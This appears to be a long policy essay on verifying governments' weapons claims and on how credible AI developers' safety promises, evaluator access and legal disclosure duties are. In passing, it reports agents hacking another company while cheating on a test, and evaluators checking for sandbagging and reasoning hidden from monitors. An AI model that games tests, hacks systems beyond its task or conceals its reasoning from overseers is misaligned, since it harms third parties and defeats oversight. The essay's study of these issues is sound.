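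The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation privately to his American counterpart in September 1989 and publicly in October. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed an internal paper two years earlier on how to get American concessions in exchange for action on the radar. An outsider in 1988 could not have told whether an official answering questions about the radar was lying or had been misled.

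The Americans were right that the Soviets had breached the treaty, but many were wrong about why. Shevardnadze told them the installation was an early-warning radar, which the builders had put in the wrong place for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). A secret CIA report had reached much the same conclusion in 1986. Telling the truth would have eased the worst American fear, that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defence, but it would also have meant admitting a treaty violation, so Soviet officials preferred a false story. A respondent caught lying may therefore be hiding something other than what the questioner fears most.

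Embarrassment can also stop a government from proving something true. From 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites, but the laser programme had failed. In February 1987 Velikhov suggested inviting Americans to the test site at Sary Shagan. Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would notice how old the equipment was, and the leadership refused. When Velikhov brought a group there in July 1989, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers that Western factories could easily buy. Any analyst who had taken the earlier lack of access as evidence of a working weapon would have been wrong.

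### Iraq's false denials, 1991 to 1996

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, ran the nuclear inspections, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, ran the rest. Iraq had to let inspectors visit any site and question anyone.

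*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) gives an inspector's account of what followed. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and described only activities that the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks, inspectors found undeclared facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. Iraq then acknowledged its weapons work over several years, as inspectors uncovered it. Iraq may have thought the original lie was worth telling because both sides expected the inspections to be short. UNSCOM thought they might take only 90 days, and Iraq assumed it could then resume its banned programmes. A government that expects inspections to end soon has little reason to protect its credibility for later questions.

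In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings and seized thousands of pages. Iraqi forces blocked the team in a car park for several days before letting it leave with the documents. Inspectors also got two progress reports on the bomb programme out of the country, and these guided their work for years. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the programme's former military head, defected to Jordan, and Iraqi officials then decided they might as well hand over many documents they had withheld.

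Iraq's answers about the nerve agent VX changed similarly. The United Nations' *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) records that in 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger effort. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of key ingredients, and acknowledged that it had decided to conceal parts of this work. For several years, then, Iraq's answers mainly reflected what it thought the inspectors could already prove.

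### Iraq's true denials, 2002 and 2003

Iraq had also told UNSCOM that it secretly destroyed its VX and key ingredients in 1991. By the time inspectors returned in November 2002, after four years away, Iraq really did not have most of what it denied having. But in their formal estimate of October 2002, quoted in Pollack's *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, American intelligence agencies stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

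The inspectors got a great deal of access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, UN and IAEA teams carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites before the invasion of March 2003, but they had judged Iraq's December 2002 declaration incomplete. Kelley writes that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003 and that the IAEA thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme, but this did not prevent the war.

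In 2006 the CIA reviewed its mistakes about Iraq's weapons in a paper that the National Security Archive (2012) later obtained. The agency blamed "analyst liabilities", including a failure to see events as a frightened dictatorship would. Time magazine put it more bluntly, saying that analysts believed Iraq was still lying because it had lied before.

That belief was reasonable about the denial itself, because Iraq would have denied having a programme whether or not it had one. The inspections deserved more weight. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had a hidden nuclear programme, and that inspectors with this much access would miss a real one 30% of the time. If the inspectors found nothing, the analyst's confidence should fall to 73%, even if the analyst ignored the denial. These figures are invented, and 73% is still high, but a government's history of lying is no reason to discount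 evidence that does not depend on its word.

Iraq had made its account harder to confirm by destroying weapons in secret, which left excavation as the only way to check it. UNMOVIC (2003), the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, reported finding anthrax DNA in two bombs it excavated at a firing range where Iraq said it had destroyed such material. This supported part of Iraq's account, but it could not show how many other bombs Iraq had destroyed.

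Late efforts to comply could also look like concealment. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN about an intercepted order from one Iraqi commander to another to "remove" mentions of nerve agents, and presented it as proof of obstruction. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study concluded that he and the intelligence agencies had misread the order. A government may well give the same order whether it is clearing away traces of an old programme or hiding a current one.

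### Iraqi scientists and their minders

Inspectors had questioned Iraqi staff since the early 1990s. United Nations (1999) lists interviews among the five main forms of UNSCOM's work, alongside studying declarations and documents, visiting sites and asking other governments for information. Richard Spertzel, a former inspector, told USINFO (2002) that the interviews were full of inconsistencies and lies. Government minders accompanied the inspectors and listened, which gave a scientist who might have wanted to talk a strong reason not to.

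On 28 January 2003, the IAEA (2003) published a joint statement saying that UNMOVIC had asked to interview 16 Iraqis in private, but none of these interviews had taken place. At least the two most recent people invited had insisted on having a witness. Iraq then agreed, under UN pressure, to let scientists speak alone. Reuters reported that by 18 February UNMOVIC had interviewed three people privately and without a tape recorder, and that others had continued to set conditions.

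Even a scientist with nothing to hide had good reason to insist on a witness. He might later have to convince Saddam Hussein's security services that he had said nothing harmful, and a witness or a tape could help him. A refusal to speak alone was therefore fairly poor evidence of weapons, though it was good evidence that the scientist was afraid. He might still be afraid without a minder in the room, since he had to go home afterwards.

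The IAEA had more success. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, reports that the agency interviewed 17 people, choosing both the people and the places. At first they would speak only with an Iraqi observer present. Later they agreed to be interviewed alone but asked for a recording, and eventually two spoke privately without one. Despite these conditions, most of the interviews significantly helped the agency understand the state of Iraq at the time. The IAEA already had years of documents and site visits to draw on, so its inspectors could recognise an answer that did not fit this evidence.

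### South Africa opens its records, 1993

For more than a decade South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. Stumpf (1995), who headed the committee that oversaw their dismantling, explains that this silence was the first phase of the country's deterrent strategy. South Africa took the weapons apart in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and then declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. It didn't say what the uranium had been for, but foreign observers guessed correctly. On 24 March 1993 President de Klerk told parliament that the country had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. It had completed six and made parts of a seventh.

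De Klerk also invited the IAEA to see the sites and records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the inspectors interviewed the main staff, visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed, and examined thousands of records from the plant that had enriched the uranium.

The hardest job was to establish that South Africa had not kept back any bomb material. Enrichment separates uranium into a small amount of product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a large amount of depleted waste. The uranium-235 that went into the plant must equal what came out in the product and the waste, plus any losses. If the declared product is too small to balance the sum, some may be missing. But Stumpf points out that the 270 or so waste cylinders contained far more uranium-235 than the bomb-grade material, and that nobody had measured that amount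 precisely. If the waste held ten times as much, for example, a 3% measurement error would equal 30% of the uranium-235 in the bomb-grade material.

The inspectors' first calculation showed an apparent gap. After they reviewed the plant's operating history, including shutdowns and chemical losses, the gap was small enough that ordinary measurement error could explain it. They also used the records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result agreed with the declared amount. Neither method would have been enough alone, and the agency said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent.

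| What South Africa said | What the inspectors compared | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It had declared all its bomb-grade uranium | Uranium fed into the plant, its output and its operating records | The exact amount of uranium-235 in the waste |
| The uranium in the weapons had gone back to civilian control | Transfer records of the weapons maker and the atomic energy corporation | How much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used |
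| It had taken the weapons apart | Logbooks for each weapon, dismantling lists and identification numbers on surviving parts | The dismantling of the first demonstration device, for which no records existed |
| It had made its underground test shafts unusable | The shafts themselves, as workers filled them with sand and concrete | Little, since the inspectors were there |

The parts that South Africa had kept mattered a good deal. In recollections published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, one inspector called it fortunate that the South Africans had saved important components from each bomb, with records of the numbers on them. They could have saved much more, but de Klerk ordered the programme's documents destroyed on 17 March 1993, and staff finished destroying them on 23 March, the day before his announcement.

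South Africa also did not let the inspectors investigate foreign suppliers, who might have been prosecuted if identified, or the military systems that would have delivered the weapons. Kelley, the only nuclear weapons engineer on the agency's staff, considered these limits reasonable. He reports that everything South Africa declared about its weapons proved true, as far as anyone could determine. His part of the work took about 30 person-days in the field, whereas inspectors in Iraq spent roughly 3,000 in the first five years.

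Despite South Africa's openness about its nuclear programme, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. That openness also covered only part of the country's past. According to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, its former chemical and biological programmes never went through international verification.

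South Africa's cooperation was probably easier to get because it had already decided to disarm and wanted other countries to know. A government that still has the weapon will not usually offer the same access. This is partly why the access was informative, since granting it would have been much more dangerous for a government with something to hide.

### How common lying is

Historians write more about false assurances than true ones, so Cuba, Sverdlovsk, Krasnoyarsk and early Iraq can't show that governments usually lie about their weapons. Historians write about Gromyko's assurance to Kennedy because it was false, but they rarely quote Kennedy's remark in the same conversation that the Soviet Union had apparently kept its obligations over Laos so far.

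Suppose governments issue 1,000 denials, of which 900 are true and 100 are lies. Half of the lies are exposed and recorded in history books, but only one true denial in a hundred attracts enough attention for anyone to check it and write it up. A reader of those books will find 50 lies and nine true denials, and may conclude that about 85% of denials are false, when the real figure is 10%.

Routine inspections produce a record of little-known cases in which governments' declarations raised no concerns. For 2010, the IAEA reported no sign of diverted nuclear material or hidden nuclear activities in 58 states that had accepted its fullest set of inspection rules, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. But states that accept the strictest rules are probably more honest than average, and the inspectors may have missed something.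 Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities without knowing that Iraq was secretly developing centrifuges to enrich uranium.

Undetected lies distort the record in the other direction, and nobody can count them. The famous cases are also unusual because someone already suspected the respondent, often on good evidence. A government that asks only when it is already suspicious will get false answers more often than one that sends every state the same questionnaire.

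Most systematic research has not examined how often governments answer such questions truthfully. Yarhi-Milo's archival study, for instance, examines which evidence leaders and intelligence services relied on, but does not count how often their adversaries told the truth. To estimate how often governments lie, a researcher would have to draw up a list of questions before anyone knew which answers were false, and then find out the truth about all of them. That would be very hard for weapons programmes.

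A government can keep up a false answer for years, even when a capable rival is pressing it for the truth. The Soviet Union maintained its false account of Sverdlovsk for 13 years and of Krasnoyarsk for at least five. Iraq concealed the scale of its VX work for about four years, even though inspectors had the right to go anywhere.

### Where AI differs from missiles and reactors

Weapons programmes left physical evidence. A plane could photograph the missile sites in Cuba, and Shevardnadze compared the Krasnoyarsk radar to an Egyptian pyramid in size. The Sverdlovsk accident killed people and animals in a line downwind. A large data centre is also easy to photograph, but a photograph does not show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. A secret training run may leave no trace that an outsider could find in the surrounding town.

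The uranium calculation applies only partly to AI. Chip-hours are a little like uranium, since compute accounting can balance them in much the same way, but anyone who has a finished model's file can copy it without using up the original. South Africa could show inspectors the melted-down cores of its bombs and match the quantities. A developer that claims to have deleted a model can show an empty disk, but cannot show that no other copy exists.

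Speed also matters more with AI. The Soviet Union worked on its radar for about a decade and never finished it, so the Americans had years to argue. A training run can be over in months. If the truth about one took as long to emerge as the truth about Sverdlovsk, it would come too late for a regulator to use.

AI development is in some ways easier to ask about than a weapons programme. Much of the work happens in private companies, whose engineers can usually resign, change employers and talk more freely than an Iraqi scientist could. Computers also generate detailed logs as they run, whereas inspectors in South Africa had to rely on brief handwritten lists for the dismantled weapons. These logs help only if the developer keeps them and lets someone else check that they are complete.

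The access that exposed Iraq's programmes will be harder to reproduce. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that the power to go anywhere and inspect anything is unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections, because it came from a military defeat. The United States and China are unlikely to accept such terms, since neither has defeated the other. South Africa is the more promising precedent for AI, but following it requires a government or developer that wants to be believed and has kept the records to support its account.

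## Promises that are costly to break, and how AI developers have kept theirs

South Africa's openness about its bombs was a costly signal, because a government still hiding one would have risked far more by offering the same access. A developer's promise of restraint can work the same way, provided a developer planning to break it would rather not make it.

### Who pays, and when

In a 2023 report for CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply four kinds of costly signal to AI. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Fearon described two of them, tied hands and sunk costs, in 1997.

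| Kind of cost | Who pays | When | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Whoever made the promise in public | Later, and only if they break it | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | Whoever funds the work | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | A large investment in test facilities |
| Instalment cost | Whoever has to keep the arrangement running | Over the following years | Tools that account for how a data centre uses its chips |
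| Reducible cost | The developer | At the start, though its later actions can offset some of it | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

The cost of a signal may be political or reputational as well as financial, and the sender may not bear all of it. CSET lists licensing rules for AI algorithms as a sunk cost, but companies bear much of the financial cost when a government introduces them, so the rules mostly show that the government was willing to upset its own industry.

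Money already spent is gone whether or not the sender keeps its word, so a sunk cost is informative only if an insincere sender would not have spent it. A test facility is therefore weak evidence, because many developers would build one anyway to satisfy customers who want models that work. An instalment cost such as chip accounting has the advantage of producing records while the sender is still paying, and a developer that suddenly stops paying gives others an early warning. A sincere sender can recover part of a reducible cost. For example, a developer that pays for interpretable models can recover some of the money by using them to find faults early, while one that never meant to look for faults recovers nothing.

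Most of the promises AI developers have made belong in the first row of the table, and their value depends heavily on whether anyone would notice a breach. Suppose a developer gains $10 million from lighter supervision by promising to stay under a compute limit, and would lose $50 million in contracts and goodwill if caught breaking the promise. If it puts the chance of being caught at 10%, the expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that plans to cheat still gains by promising. At 30%, the expected loss is $15 million, and it would do better not to promise. The break-even chance is 20%. Doubling the penalty would halve that chance, but no penalty deters a developer that is sure nobody will find out. Vague wording has the same effect as secrecy, because outsiders may see everything the developer did and still be unable to show that it broke its promise.

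### How others misread the signal

A government can make a real sacrifice and still send the wrong message. CSET cites American efforts to promote "democratic AI", with protections for human rights and privacy. These efforts show a commitment to certain values, but may also alienate partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional.

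Companies and governments may also interpret costs differently. A chief executive who delays a profitable product may think the lost revenue proves the company's caution, while a foreign ministry may conclude that the product wasn't ready. CSET thinks signals are more credible when a government and its companies send compatible ones, which is difficult to arrange when their interests differ. If a government promises restraint while its largest developers announce record spending, a rival has to decide which to believe.

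AI systems can add to confusion about intentions by doing things nobody ordered. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* points out that people readily see intentions where there are none. It also cites research suggesting that national security experts may forgive a rival's human error more easily than an error by an AI-directed system. In 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not intended this. If the agents had hacked a foreign ministry instead, its government might well have thought the attack was deliberate.

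### What a harmless developer would have to show

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that developers and militaries need better ways to prove that they are not a significant danger to others. Without such proof, he expects them to cut corners on safety for fear that less careful rivals will overtake them.

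Under Brundage's standard, outsiders should be highly confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else cause one, or let thieves steal technology that could. They should also be confident that its statements about risks and about how people use its systems are complete and accurate. The developer must also not intend to cause harm, and if that changed, outsiders would have to see signs of it early enough to act.

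Brundage proposes that neutral auditors vouch for claims without publishing the secrets behind them, and that rivals exchange information in small steps as trust grows. Governments would need to track compute, since proof that one project is harmless does little to reassure a rival that suspects a second, hidden one. Brundage would also pay whistleblowers anywhere in the world for exposing false claims, as the American financial regulator does for fraud. In the example of the $50 million penalty, such payments would raise the cheat's estimate of the chance of exposure, perhaps past 20%. He also wants high-profile trials of the approach, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

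Brundage allows that some governments may not want to look harmless, because they hope to deter an enemy, and that others may refuse to give up the flexibility they would have to sacrifice to prove their intentions. He wrote before the 2024 US election and thought that no pre-release testing of AI models had come close to his standard. He saw companies' voluntary commitments to the White House as an attempt to communicate good intentions, but not yet a credible one.

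### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

A broken promise, like a false answer about plans, is a lie only if the speaker already intended something else when they spoke. A developer that openly replaces a promise with a new policy has probably changed its mind, whereas one that stands by the promise but hasn't done the work has failed to deliver. Some promises are so vague that almost nothing a developer did would clearly break them.

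OpenAI's best-known promise is hard to classify for this last reason. In July 2023 it committed 20% of its compute to research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and created the Superalignment team to lead the work. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team never got close to 20%. According to a New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised in April 2026, the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

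OpenAI gives a different account. In a 2024 letter, it said it had pledged at least 20% of the compute "we had secured" to AI safety, and denied having promised that compute to the Superalignment team. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed the 20% figure in August 2024.

The two accounts are partly about what the pledge meant. One person told Fortune, according to Quartz, that OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. The size of the pledge also depends on whether the percentage applied to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or to everything it acquired later. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and the amount doubled each year, 20% of everything over four years would be 300 units, while 20% of the original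 stock would be 20 units, one-fifteenth as much. Spread evenly over the four years, the smaller promise would take up only 0.6% of the company's compute in the fourth year.

If the anonymous sources are right, OpenAI failed to deliver to the team on either reading of the pledge, because the 1% or 2% they reported is well below even 5%. But the team closed less than a year into the four-year period, and OpenAI could say that it had planned to provide more compute later, or that other safety work counted. Nobody outside the company can check without published figures. These reports also don't show what OpenAI's leaders intended in July 2023. A better pledge would have named the amount of compute, the recipient and the date, and required someone outside the company to measure the compute delivered.

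### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the promises with what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

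The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average for this is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The higher figure can't be right if, as the paper also reports, 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.

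A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that a company broke a promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. A high score also may not mean that a company changed what it did. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models of that kind. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them.

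Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the wording of the promises and the lack of any system for monitoring them. For instance, companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine a developer admitting it had done the opposite. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". A company behind its competitors could read this as a promise about models it might never build.

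On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say their later, more detailed results largely agree with hers. The companies' brief answers therefore gave roughly the right impression of their public record, although both the answers and the record came from the companies.

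Sixteen companies made more specific commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit in early 2025, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Anyone can check whether a company published a document by a certain date. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that companies had fallen short. Four more companies signed on after the Seoul summit, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later counted 12 published policies for the 20 signatories in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The others had not done what they promised, whatever they had intended in Seoul. The promise about intolerable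 risk is much harder to check or to break, because each company sets its own thresholds and can move them.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

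Anthropic changed its mind and put the new position in writing, so a government reading the current policy would not be deceived. The change also does not show that the company was insincere when it made the original promise. But a rival or regulator that had relied on the old text was still left without the protection it expected, just as it would have been if the promise had been false from the start.

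According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic has since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, as has OpenAI, on the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. This suggests that Anthropic would slow down if its competitors did, whereas its old pledge addressed the harder question of whether it would slow down alone.

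Anthropic seems to have faced little penalty for freeing itself from any constraint the pledge had imposed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but its reviewers still gave the company a C+ overall, the same as in the previous edition of its index and the best of the nine companies graded. Customers and staff may have reacted in ways that the index does not capture. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. This probably reduces the penalty for each company, because a customer who objects to one company's decision has few leading developers left to switch to.

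### Letting evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluators were to have about the same access as employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord with a looser promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

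A company risks more by opening its files than by publishing a policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI soon tried to limit that risk. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

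By early October, Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge by choosing Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and the credibility of Faculty's findings will depend on them.

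On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. It will get unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged. Few outsiders have had evidence of this kind, and Apollo plans to publish two reports on it.

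The access still falls well short of an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will study a narrower question than it had proposed. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

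Under one of the terms, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This gives OpenAI a veto over some evidence. But the term is also useful, because attestation turns an employee's informal remark into a statement the company must stand behind. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

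OpenAI's explanation is that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time and says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also says that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can fairly claim to be keeping those commitments, which were easier to keep than Altman's pledge. Thezvi noticed that the announcement did not mention that pledge. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can choose which one to be judged by, so a questioner should ask about the stricter one by name.

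OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the missing access is late or the company has decided against it. But they can tell what is missing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, listed the gaps quickly because everyone understands roughly what an employee can read and whom an employee can talk to. Nobody could have listed them if the promise had been for "appropriate" access.

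The pledge also depends on employees feeling free to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

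### What companies write on voluntary questionnaires

Questionnaires require less of AI developers than embedded evaluators do, and several organisations send them. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to nine companies, mostly about matters the companies had not made public. Sixteen were about whistleblower policies, and others covered outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The response rate was 56%, compared with 63% (five out of eight) for the December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025) describes in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

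The five companies that replied to the survey also received the five highest grades. This is weak evidence that silence is a bad sign, because replying is itself one of the index's 37 indicators, and the seven expert reviewers used the answers as evidence for others. Z.ai, which replied, scored 0.88 out of 4.3, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, scored 0.87. xAI's silence is slightly stronger evidence, because it had answered the previous survey and so evidently could have answered this one. But a company might also stop replying because it is busy or annoyed, and the index does not give xAI's reason.

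The institute says that it cannot independently verify what companies claim and must assume that their official reports are true. Its reviewers compare the companies' answers with published documents, press reports and benchmark results. This may expose contradictions but will seldom reveal what a company has kept secret. The reviewers concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial and political conduct.

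The answers can still be useful if they are specific. In a survey published a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI about outside testing of its o3 model. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said that the testers had received both early versions and the final release candidates. Any of those organisations could have contradicted a false answer, which made giving one much riskier than offering a general assurance that OpenAI takes outside testing seriously.

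The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, uses 100 indicators to assess how much developers disclose, and its graders look for precise answers. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI described its training data as a mixture of public information, material from partners, and contributions from users and trainers. The graders objected that this did not make clear exactly how OpenAI acquired the data. They can mark an answer down for vagueness just by reading it, but they would need access to the company to check whether a precise answer is true.

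The G7 group of wealthy democracies also has a voluntary reporting scheme, the Hiroshima process, under which developers describe how they manage risks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published a comparison of their submissions in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for taking part, which they earn by submitting a detailed report, without having to prove that it is true. A regulator can still use the submissions to see which practices developers say they have in common and to choose which claims to investigate.

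### Asking for specific assurances

METR asked a narrower set of questions in 2025, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release to see whether the model could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. As part of the test, METR reviewed the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, looking for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. But METR had not seen how OpenAI trained the model. If training had taught GPT-5 to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, for example, a reviewer would have found nothing and drawn the wrong conclusion.

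METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" and reported in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. Each assurance could support or undermine a test that METR was running anyway, and the questions were about facts that OpenAI's engineers already knew. Many employees would recognise a statement about what a particular stage of training rewarded as true or false, whereas a developer's answer to whether its model is safe is an opinion.

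OpenAI still had an interest in a favourable report, and METR did not claim to have confirmed every answer. METR's Lucas Sato said that the published report left out details of the checklist and its specific wording, but that no redaction had affected the conclusions. For its later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to a newer questionnaire and access to the model's raw reasoning. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Readers can learn that METR found the answers helpful, but they cannot judge them for themselves. If OpenAI let METR publish the questions without the answers, other experts could at least point out anything METR had forgotten to ask.

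## Questions that the law requires developers to answer

METR could publish only what OpenAI approved, and the Future of Life Institute could do little about the four companies that ignored its survey. A regulator with legal powers is in a stronger position because it can choose the questions and punish a company for refusing to answer or for misleading it. These compelled answers differ from cheap talk because the company may be punished for a false one. How much the regulator should trust them depends on the size of the penalty and how likely the company thinks it is to be caught.

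### When a lie stops paying

The break-even calculation for a broken promise works for a false answer too. If a lie would gain a developer *G*, and the regulator would discover it with probability *q* and impose a penalty *F*, a developer that cares only about money has no reason to lie when:

*q* × *F* ≥ *G*

The EU's AI Act provides a real figure for *F*. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies if the provider intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

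A company with a turnover of €20 billion thus faces a penalty of at most €600 million. If it puts the chance of detection at 10%, its expected penalty is at most €60 million. Lying to avoid a delay costing €200 million would still save it money on average, as it would at any chance of detection below one in three.

The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a company that sells €50 million a year, that is 30% of annual sales, a much stronger deterrent than 3%. The 3% limit is a weaker deterrent for a company that is growing fast. If turnover triples in a year, 3% of the previous year's sales is only 1% of the current year's.

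These are maximum fines, and a company may expect to pay much less. The Commission must consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Also, the company pays the fine, while the executive who decides how to answer may collect a bonus for the launch and leave before the Commission finds out.

Deterrence is harder still when the truth would itself bring a fine. Suppose that admitting a breach costs the company *A* for certain. If it lies and the regulator finds out, it pays *A* plus a further fine *L* for the lie. Lying then stops paying only when:

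*q* ≥ *A* / (*A* + *L*)

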